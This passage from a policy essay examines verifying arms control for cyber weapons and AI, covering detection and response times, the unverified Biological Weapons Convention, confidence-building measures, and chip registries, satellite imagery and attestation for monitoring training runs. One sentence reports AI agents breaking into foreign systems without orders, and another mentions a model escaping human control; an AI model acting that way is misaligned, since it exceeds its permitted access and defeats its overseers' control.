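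Daley expects the old argument to return over any limit on the computing power used to train AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They will rarely have good figures, and Nelson (2018) argues in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that negotiators without reliable probabilities tend to plan for the worst case, which makes almost any agreement look inadequate. Daley suggests that experts test possible ways of cheating before the negotiations and publish how uncertain they are about the results. He thinks the decision would still be political, but opponents would find it harder to treat every imaginable way of cheating as a reason to reject an agreement.

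### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought the test ban debate paid too little attention to what would follow a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He put the question to a wider audience in January 1961 in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?"

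*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's pessimism about how states would respond to a detected violation. He expected world opinion to forget violations quickly, and injured governments to hesitate because they had other business with the violator. A government might respond only by restoring the military balance, for example by building the weapons the treaty had banned. That would be a weak deterrent, because the cheat would gain if undetected and lose nothing if caught. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, other states had to be ready to leave the violator worse off than before, and to accept higher defence spending and a faster arms race in order to do so.

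The treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports much of his pessimism. Its inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides had destroyed the banned missiles. The United States became aware of the Russian violation after 2010, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2020). It raised the violation in meetings from 2013, but Russia kept denying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). By 2018 American officials had told Russia the missile's designation, 9M729, and the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy it. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it gained only the freedom to build similar missiles, so Russia was no worse off than if it had left the treaty openly.

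The end of New START was similar. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, but the United States kept to the treaty's limits until it expired in February 2026, as NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of the treaty, complains. *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (Perkovich and Acton, 2010) concludes that in a world without nuclear weapons, enforcement would be harder and more important than verification. Roberts adds that enforcement gets more complicated when many states belong to a treaty, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. In the 1990s, for example, Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's weapons.

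A slow response to a violation can still be sensible. Egel and Vaynman point out that neither the SS-25 nor the Krasnoyarsk radar ended the treaty it violated. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty while the earlier violations were still unresolved. The United States could wait because neither violation threatened its ability to retaliate.

### Is there enough time to respond?

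Nitze's standard and Iklé's question lead to a simple condition. Verification is good enough if

time to detect + time to respond < time to decisive gain

The time to detect runs from the start of the cheating until others detect it. The time to respond runs from detection until the response takes effect, and includes the time spent arguing about what to do. The time to decisive gain runs from the start of the cheating until the cheater has an advantage that others can no longer undo.

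Brown had to make this kind of calculation in April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests because of the Iranian revolution. According to The New York Times, he said that regaining the ability to verify SALT II adequately would take about a year. He did not think the gap would be decisive, because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to develop a new missile in violation of the treaty.

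The table applies the condition to four kinds of cheating. The times are rough assumptions for illustration.

| Violation | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time to decisive gain | Is there enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly building a larger missile force | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | Yes |
| Making and using a new cyber tool | Often only after use | Days to months | Days | No |
| Training an undeclared AI model | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | Yes, if the response stops the training |
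| Copying a finished AI model | Minutes to months | Days or longer | Minutes | No |

A cyber tool leaves the least time for inspection. A government with a capable AI model could make an exploit overnight and use it between two monthly inspections. But to do serious damage, it usually needs access to an important system, which takes longer to get. That should give the victim more time to respond, but intruders such as Volt Typhoon can stay hidden for years. Once defenders find an intruder, they can often change passwords and close the entry point within days, so the main problem with pre-positioning (gaining access before an attack) is how long detection takes.

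With an undeclared training run, the response is more likely to be the problem. Suppose a secret run takes four months and monitors notice it after one, perhaps from its electricity use. Other governments are in time if they can get it stopped within two months, but if they can only train a similar model themselves, they will finish in the fifth month at the earliest, after the cheat has its model. Iklé also thought this kind of response was a poor deterrent. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. He writes that monitors who find the run only after someone has copied the finished model provide "information, not a warning".

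Model weights can be copied very quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 minutes. The copy is of little use until someone runs it, and running it on a large scale takes many chips, so a decisive gain may take days or weeks. But a government responding to the copying would have to find every copy, and its investigators could never be sure they had. Securing the weights beforehand therefore matters more here than anything a government could do afterwards.

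Negotiators can also choose limits that lengthen the time a cheat needs to make a decisive gain. American officials said that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran extended the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A limit on training compute could work the same way if governments set it well below the level they fear, so that a cheat would need longer to reach that level. But nobody knows exactly where that level is, and better training methods keep lowering it.

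### When one violation is enough

Brown's double bind worked because a larger missile force was both more useful and easier to see. A cyber arsenal can become more useful without becoming easier to see. A government could hide a thousand exploits for products its rival does not use without changing the military balance. One hidden way into a port's control systems could matter far more if the rival needed that port to send troops to a war.

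Negotiators would therefore have to define militarily significant cheating by target and effect. They might count any access that could delay a mobilisation by several days. But a state may not know which of its systems are that important until it needs them, and if it does, it will hesitate to give its rival a list. Access that is harmless one year could also become decisive the next.

Ford, a former American arms control official, describes a similar problem with nuclear disarmament. If every other country had given up its nuclear weapons, a single hidden bomb would be militarily significant at once. A few more bombs matter much less among states that already have large arsenals. Ford assumed China had 200 to 300 weapons in 2009, and thought that material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. Material for one or two bombs would be significant for a country that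 had none.

An undeclared AI model could resemble either case. If an agreement lets both sides train very capable models, a secret run slightly over the limit may bring only a small lead. If it bans models beyond a certain ability, the first model to exceed the limit has no rival, and its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. Krass preferred complete bans because they are easier to verify, since anyone who sees a banned weapon has found a violation without having to count. But by Ford's argument, a ban also shortens the time a violator needs to make a decisive gain, even though it may make the violation quicker to detect.

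How much one undeclared model matters depends on how long a lead in AI lasts, which nobody knows. Daley thinks rivals could agree to warn each other of large training runs if they expect any lead to be brief. If a lead could become permanent, a single undeclared model would matter most, but an agreement would also be least likely, because the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring.

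### Can stronger defences make cheating tolerable?

A government can also change how much cheating would be decisive. Krass notes that a state with a secure ability to retaliate can tolerate substantial shifts in the nuclear balance. Missile submarines provide that security because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all, even if it has cheated on a treaty.

Resilient computer systems could serve a similar purpose. If a water utility can work its pumps by hand and a hospital can restore its records from backups, an attack disrupts them for hours or days instead of weeks. That makes an intruder's access worth less, so other governments can tolerate more undetected cheating. These measures don't require inspectors or the rival's agreement, and they work against criminals too. They are less provocative than missile defences, which the superpowers limited in 1972 partly because a well-defended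 country might be more willing to strike first.

This is a good argument for ordinary attacks on infrastructure, and governments have reason to act on it whether or not they sign an agreement. But protecting infrastructure is harder than the comparison with submarines suggests. A few surviving submarines are enough to deter an attack, while a country has thousands of utilities and the attacker can choose the weakest. AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, but industrial equipment often runs for years without an update.

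Resilience also does not settle the political argument about how much verification is adequate. The United States had a secure retaliatory force throughout the SALT debates, but the critics still wanted to catch small violations because they thought even a slight Soviet advantage would have political effects. A government with excellent backups could take the same view of a rival's hidden access.

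With AI, defenders would not know in advance what to protect. A government could use an undeclared model to break into networks, design weapons, or speed up its research on the next model. Backups and manual controls would limit the damage from break-ins but would not help against the other uses.

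## Is an agreement that cannot be verified worth having?

For some promises about cyber weapons and AI, no known method of checking would catch cheating in time to respond. Governments have signed such promises before. The most ambitious is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlaws a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspectors, and which the Soviet Union was already violating the day it took effect.

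### The arguments on each side

Supporters of such agreements argue that a written rule changes behaviour even when nobody can enforce it. Every government knows what is forbidden, so none breaks the rule through a misunderstanding. Governments that mean to comply write the rule into national law, close the offices that did the forbidden work and stop training people for it. After 20 years, few officers have built careers on the weapon and few will lobby for it. An official who discovers a secret programme can report a crime, which is easier than objecting to a policy. If a violation is discovered, allies have a common reason to condemn it, and the injured state can impose sanctions without looking like the aggressor.

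Opponents reply that these effects are strongest in countries that would have behaved well anyway. A government with independent courts and a free press will probably keep the rule, while a secretive rival breaks it and gains an advantage. The agreement may also make officials complacent, so they spend less on defences and explain away signs of cheating. If violations go unpunished, governments take the next agreement less seriously.

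The risk a state takes by signing an agreement it cannot verify depends partly on what it gives up. A government that has already decided to scrap a weapon loses little by promising to do so, even if its rival cheats. The United States had already decided to scrap its biological weapons when governments began to negotiate the ban on them.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 on the grounds that the weapons had little military use, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The final text bans developing, producing,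 stockpiling and transferring the weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA fact sheet 13 international conventions and agreements* (2026). A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, some run by three ministries and others by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, puts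 the workforce at 65,000.

Historians can't be sure how much the lack of inspectors contributed to the Soviet decision to cheat, because the documents on it are still secret and they have to infer the reasons from interviews and circumstances. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, identifies six factors, one of which was the high probability of keeping the programme secret. Others had little to do with the treaty. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and its armed forces wanted any technology they thought the United States might have. Its biologists needed money to catch up in genetics, a field Stalin had suppressed. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly said that the party leadership would never pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Inspections would have made cheating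 riskier, but they might also have kept the Soviet Union from signing.

Without inspections, the United States also could not show that it was keeping the treaty. American agencies made this worse by using a double agent, until 1971, to tell the Soviet Union falsely that the American programme was continuing in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they believed the United States was doing the same. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Even if he is right, a government that honestly keeps an unverified treaty has no good way to reassure a rival that suspects it of cheating.

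### How the programme came to light

In 1979 an anthrax epidemic broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but for ten years they could not prove anything.

The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces the Soviet response through internal Kremlin papers. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, worked from talking points that read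 "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted the programme and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let the United States and Britain visit its military laboratories, but it dragged out the talks on how the visits would work until they lapsed in 1996. Western aid for converting civilian sites to peaceful work opened those sites to foreigners, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has denied that an offensive programme ever existed.

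This history only partly supports the argument about whistleblowers. Pasechnik told The Spectator (1993) that he learned of the treaty violation only after he had defected. The Guardian (2001) reported in his obituary that he had long been unaware of it but had grown increasingly distressed by the work. The treaty was therefore not what first troubled him, and a state that runs a secret programme can also keep its own scientists from knowing that the work is illegal.

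The treaty mattered more after Pasechnik's revelations, because it let the United States and Britain treat the Soviet programme as a broken promise. Their leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. But the two governments imposed no serious penalty. They also wanted Gorbachev's help with German reunification and nuclear arms cuts, and President Bush did not mention the revelations when he met Gorbachev in December 1989. Iklé had predicted this sort of hesitation 30 years earlier.

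Some evidence suggests that the treaty also gave false assurance. Zilinskas writes that few people understood its weaknesses until the revelations of 1989 to 1992, and that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. But the United States had renounced its biological weapons before the treaty existed, so it would have had no biological arsenal even without the treaty. Governments also continued to pursue arms control after the revelations. In January 1993 they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature, with the inspectors that the earlier treaty lacked.

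### The failed protocol and the surviving norm

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification system in talks that began in 1995. Under the chairman's final draft, governments would have declared some of their biological facilities, inspectors would have visited a selection of them, and members could have demanded an investigation of a suspicious site. The draft's supporters wanted to make any government planning a secret programme less confident that it would stay secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. That aim is sensible if Zilinskas is right about the Soviet decision.

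The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that nobody could keep an accurate list of them. He argued that inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might learn secrets about American biodefence and commercial products.

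Mahley's argument is strong against anyone who expected the protocol to detect cheating, but weaker against the supporters' more modest aim, because a small chance of discovery can still worry a government with a lot to hide. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake. The talks might have failed anyway, since some delegations wanted the protocol to abolish export controls that the United States was determined to keep. That December, barely an hour before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, according to Frontline's *Verification woes*.

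Mahley insisted that the treaty's 143 members were still bound by the ban and by their duty to punish violators at home. Membership has since grown to 190, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, which finds that the norm against biological weapons is strong but the institutions that support it are weak. Governments accused of having such weapons deny it, and none claims a right to them.

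That is a real achievement, but denials are easy to make. In 2025 the US State Department assessed that North Korea had a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) describes concerns in the same State Department report about research in Russia, Iran and China. The treaty gives nobody the means to confirm or refute these claims.

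A working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Its last 2026 session is due to run from 7 to 11 December. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead development of an AI verification system for the treaty. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. But software can only analyse information that states provide or others collect. It cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*

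### Gas, orbit and the withdrawals of 1991

Other unverified promises have done better. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas and germs in war, on condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. They kept their weapons so they could retaliate. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country would keep to the ban but was "fully prepared" to reply in kind.

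Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other's troops or cities. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. This pattern suggests that fear of retaliation did more than the law to prevent the use of gas. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But the study also found that treaties helped by making clear to both sides what restraint they could expect.

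The use of gas is also hard to hide. When Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, UN investigators confirmed the attacks and found that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from several Western states. SIPRI (2025) traces the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls, to that investigation. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but did not punish Iraq. The rule against using gas led other states to tighten their export controls, but it did not protect Iran.

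The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no known violation. Its members gave up little, because a missile in a silo is always within reach of its target, while an orbiting warhead is overhead only now and then. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states find it easier to ban weapons before their armed forces come to rely on them. The treaty may soon face a harder test. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. Thirteen of the council's 15 members voted for the resolution, and that support would have been harder to arrange if the treaty had not existed.

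In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia made large cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons without signing anything. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take all short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads with no inspections. Both had reasons to act whatever the other did, because the weapons had lost much of their purpose and a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled them. American officials later said they were concerned that Russia had not kept all its promises, and nobody can tell whether it did because neither side counted the other's warheads. Russia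 still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

### Few agreements have had independent checks

A government that signed only verifiable agreements would sign few. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all, not even a procedure for consultation. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired.

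These figures come from a two-day research event, and the categories look loose. New START counts as independently verified, although its inspectors worked for the two governments. A different definition would change the totals, but the drop from 17 to none is too large for that alone to explain. The figures also don't measure whether the unverified agreements worked.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues attribute the boom of the 1990s to a rare combination of trust and shared vulnerability. If they are right, governments that want near-term limits on AI may have to choose between an unverified agreement and no agreement.

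### Which conditions hold for cyber operations and AI?

The promises that lasted met at least one of three conditions: cheating offered little, states had their own reasons for restraint, or others would notice a breach. The Soviet promise on biological weapons met none of them. The table gives rough ratings of some promises about cyber operations and AI on the same conditions.

| Promise | Temptation to cheat | Reasons for restraint anyway | Would others notice a breach? | Record |
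|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in war (1925) | Highest against victims who cannot retaliate | Fear of retaliation | Yes | Kept between Germany and Britain, broken against weaker opponents |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Low | Missiles on the ground work better | Probably | No known breach |
| No biological weapons (1972) | High for the Soviet Union | Few | Only through an accident or a defector | Broken for at least 17 years |
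| Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons (1991–92) | Moderate | Fear of losing control of them | In part | Largely kept, as far as anyone can tell |
| No damage to critical infrastructure (UN norm) | High in a crisis | Fear of retaliation | Usually | Attacks continue |
| No pre-positioning for sabotage | High | Few | Often not for years | No agreement |
| Humans, not AI, decide on nuclear use (2024) | Low, unless a state fears a surprise attack | Leaders want to keep the decision | No | Too early to tell |
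| No training of AI models above a limit | High | Fear of losing control of the model | Not without monitoring | No agreement |

Like the Geneva Protocol, rules on cyber attacks let a state that accepts them keep tools for retaliation, so it loses little if its rival cheats. False assurance is also a smaller danger than it was with biological weapons, because hospitals and power companies have to defend themselves against criminals whatever governments promise. The main drawback of an unverified rule on cyber attacks is therefore that unpunished violations weaken respect for rules. Some governments in the UN talks have already complained of poor compliance with the existing norms.

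A ban on pre-positioning looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a violation can stay hidden for years. Without some way to find intruders, such a ban would mostly restrain governments that already intended to comply.

The outlook for AI agreements varies even more from one promise to another. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival could not observe a breach of such a rule. The agreement is still useful because few leaders want a machine to make that decision, and because officials in both countries can cite the agreement when someone proposes more automation.

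A limit on training would be much harder to leave unverified. If a secret training run could bring a large or lasting lead, the side that complied might lose a great deal. A government would have its own reason to comply only if it feared that the model might escape human control, because cheating would then endanger it as well as its rivals. The withdrawals of 1991 worked partly because both governments had a similar fear about their own weapons. But governments may not fear AI as much, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see mainly the advantage of cheating.

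Whistleblowers might do more to enforce a limit on AI than they did to enforce the ban on biological weapons in the Soviet Union, because training a leading model takes many skilled people and some of them would know about the limit. But an employee in California can speak to a journalist or a lawyer, while one in a closed military laboratory may have to flee the country first, as Pasechnik did. Whistleblowers could therefore expose cheating on an unverified limit much sooner in open countries than in secretive ones.

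### Lewis's doubts

James Lewis, who sees no room for new cyber norms at the UN, is at least as sceptical about agreements on AI. After researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, some people called for an international agreement to stop the use of AI for biological weapons. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes these calls as "disconnected from reality". He thinks an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and a shared belief that governments must act on it. It also needs a small group of participants that includes China. Writing in August 2026, he found China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and warned that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down.

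Lewis also argues that AI would not remove the main obstacle to biological warfare. The weapons are easy to make, but they are unpredictable and may infect the side that uses them. This is a reason to worry less about AI and biological weapons, but it also weakens his case against an agreement, because unverified promises have worked best for weapons that states did not much want. The Soviet programme suggests that some states may want biological weapons anyway, since its generals apparently saw a use for them, at least in a war that had already gone nuclear.

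His view that nobody was ready to talk is less convincing than his account of what an agreement requires. In September 2026, less than a month after his article, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps do not limit what either country may build, so they do not contradict his doubts about an agreement that would set such limits.

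### Confidence-building measures

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and make them less opaque to each other. They do not change the balance of power, and no system enforces them. The Atlantic Council traces them to the crises over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. The first was a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. In 1972 the superpowers agreed on a code of conduct for naval encounters, and in 1975 the Helsinki Final Act provided for advance notice of large military exercises.

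These measures are meant to prevent accidental war rather than cheating. Two governments may both want to avoid a war and still start one, because each mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack. A warning beforehand or a telephone call afterwards can prevent or correct the mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues for using such measures with AI on the grounds that states share an interest in avoiding accidental war. A state that announces an exercise gives up no weapons, so it has little to lose if its rival breaks the arrangement. The rival can also see whether the exercise takes place as announced.

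The same logic could apply to AI agents that break into foreign systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, a prompt explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. China would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, but that would be easier if it came with technical records and before any accusation. INSS's *To Prevent a Great Power War* (2026) summarises the analyst Tom Lynch's argument that the United States and China are not ready for arms control but could soon agree on modest measures of this kind, and build trust for more.

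One reason not to expect too much is that a state can send false information. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part while running a secret weapons programme, which the reports did not expose. A notice about an exercise is easier to check than a declaration about a laboratory, and a declaration about an AI model may be as hard to check as one about a laboratory.

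A hotline helps only if both sides use it. War on the Rocks concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, and Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, ask why Beijing ignores Washington's "red phone". In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

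## Does AI's need for chips and data centres make it easier to verify?

A limit on training AI models would be risky without verification, because a secret training run could give whoever broke the limit a large lead. But training is much harder to hide than developing a cyber weapon. One person can write an exploit on a laptop, while training a leading AI model takes a building full of scarce chips and enough electricity for a town.

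### How much equipment a training run needs

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, told developers to report to the government. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most used for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets about 4 × 10¹⁴. The run therefore takes

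10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips running continuously. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Together they would use roughly 40 megawatts, about the same as 30,000 American homes. About 8,000 chips could do the same work in a year, but the developer would have to keep them hidden for longer and might end up with an outdated model.

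Few companies can make such chips, so inspectors would have a short list of factories to watch. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies supply nearly all of the high-speed memory they need. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer, produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck for now. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

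### What satellites can see

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about data centres without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much computing happens below. They estimated from the number, type and size of the cooling units that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Almost identical buildings in the northern part of the site had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably did not hold AI chips. Cottier and Bye checked whether a building was running by looking for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured ghosts that turning fans leave in the images.

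They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. The three buildings in operation probably held 105,000 chips of one model and 8,000 of an older one, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power and would need less than three days.

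The images also gave warning well before the site began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, shows land clearance beginning in October 2023 and the first building operating in June 2025, 20 months later.

These estimates are rough. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the same run could take anywhere from three to more than eleven weeks. They also had public information that they would not have for a secret site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and Huawei published information about its servers and chips.

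A bigger limitation is that satellite images show how much computing a site could do, but not what the computing is for. A cooling tower looks the same whether the chips below it are training a model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips without information about the customers. To get that information, a government would need its rival's cooperation.

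### From the chip factory to the training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, break the task into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have undeclared data centres, or large numbers of chips spread over many places?

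A cheat will target the weakest check, so the system is only about as good as that check. The last question resembles the one inspectors couldn't answer under the 100-exploit treaty, because they again have to show that nothing is missing from a list. But this time they would be looking for thousands of chips and a large power supply, which are harder to hide than a file.

Verification could start at the chip factories. A registry would record each AI chip's serial number and owner, and companies would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors could compare these records with what left the factory. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a precedent from arms control, the missile plant at Votkinsk, where for thirteen years thirty American inspectors watched every truck that left. Governments would also have to count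 the chips already sold.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several smaller sites. But a chip registry would have to be very complete. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, each with about three quarters of the computing power of an H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 38,000 of them, so a registry that lost track of 4 per cent could miss a whole run.

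Existing controls are too leaky to meet that goal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly misstating where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services, which rent out computers located elsewhere. A registry would correctly show a rented chip's owner and address, but not who was using it.

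Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, but it covers only sites that a government admits it has. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that early safeguards on civilian nuclear power focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though each country's programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

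Inspectors could also check a chip's location between visits by having it reply to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The reply gives away little about the exact site. But the method relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering first.

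Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing, which they could partly infer from the traffic between them. In training, thousands of chips adjust one model together and must constantly exchange results. Chips that run a finished model work in much smaller groups and send out mainly text. Devices that both governments have examined could copy the traffic inside a data centre and check whether it fits the declared work.

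A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal links but only a slow link to everything else. That link can carry a model's answers but is too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors would not have to see any code. This option would suit data centres that only run models, since it would also block permitted training.

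Another approach is attestation, in which the chip produces evidence of what it has done. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a key that the owner cannot read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties agree on a program and run it on encrypted data, so that each sees the result but not the other's secrets. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

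Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could hack the current versions. A government that owns the chips would have plenty of time to take them apart, and its rival would also have to trust the company that made them. The alternative is to put a separate secure processor next to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work.

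Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. Inspectors would rerun the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and check whether they got the same model. They would do this on a small cluster of computers that both governments had checked, so that the developer's secrets could not leak. Power meters would show how much computing the data centre had done in total. If the declared work was genuine and added up to that total, no capacity would be left for a secret training run.

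A short calculation shows how well sampling might work. Suppose a site the size of Horinger uses 36 days' worth of its capacity for a forbidden run and covers the gap in its records with invented work. About a tenth of the year's records are then false. If inspectors repeat 30 intervals, and a false one always fails the test, they will catch the cheat with probability

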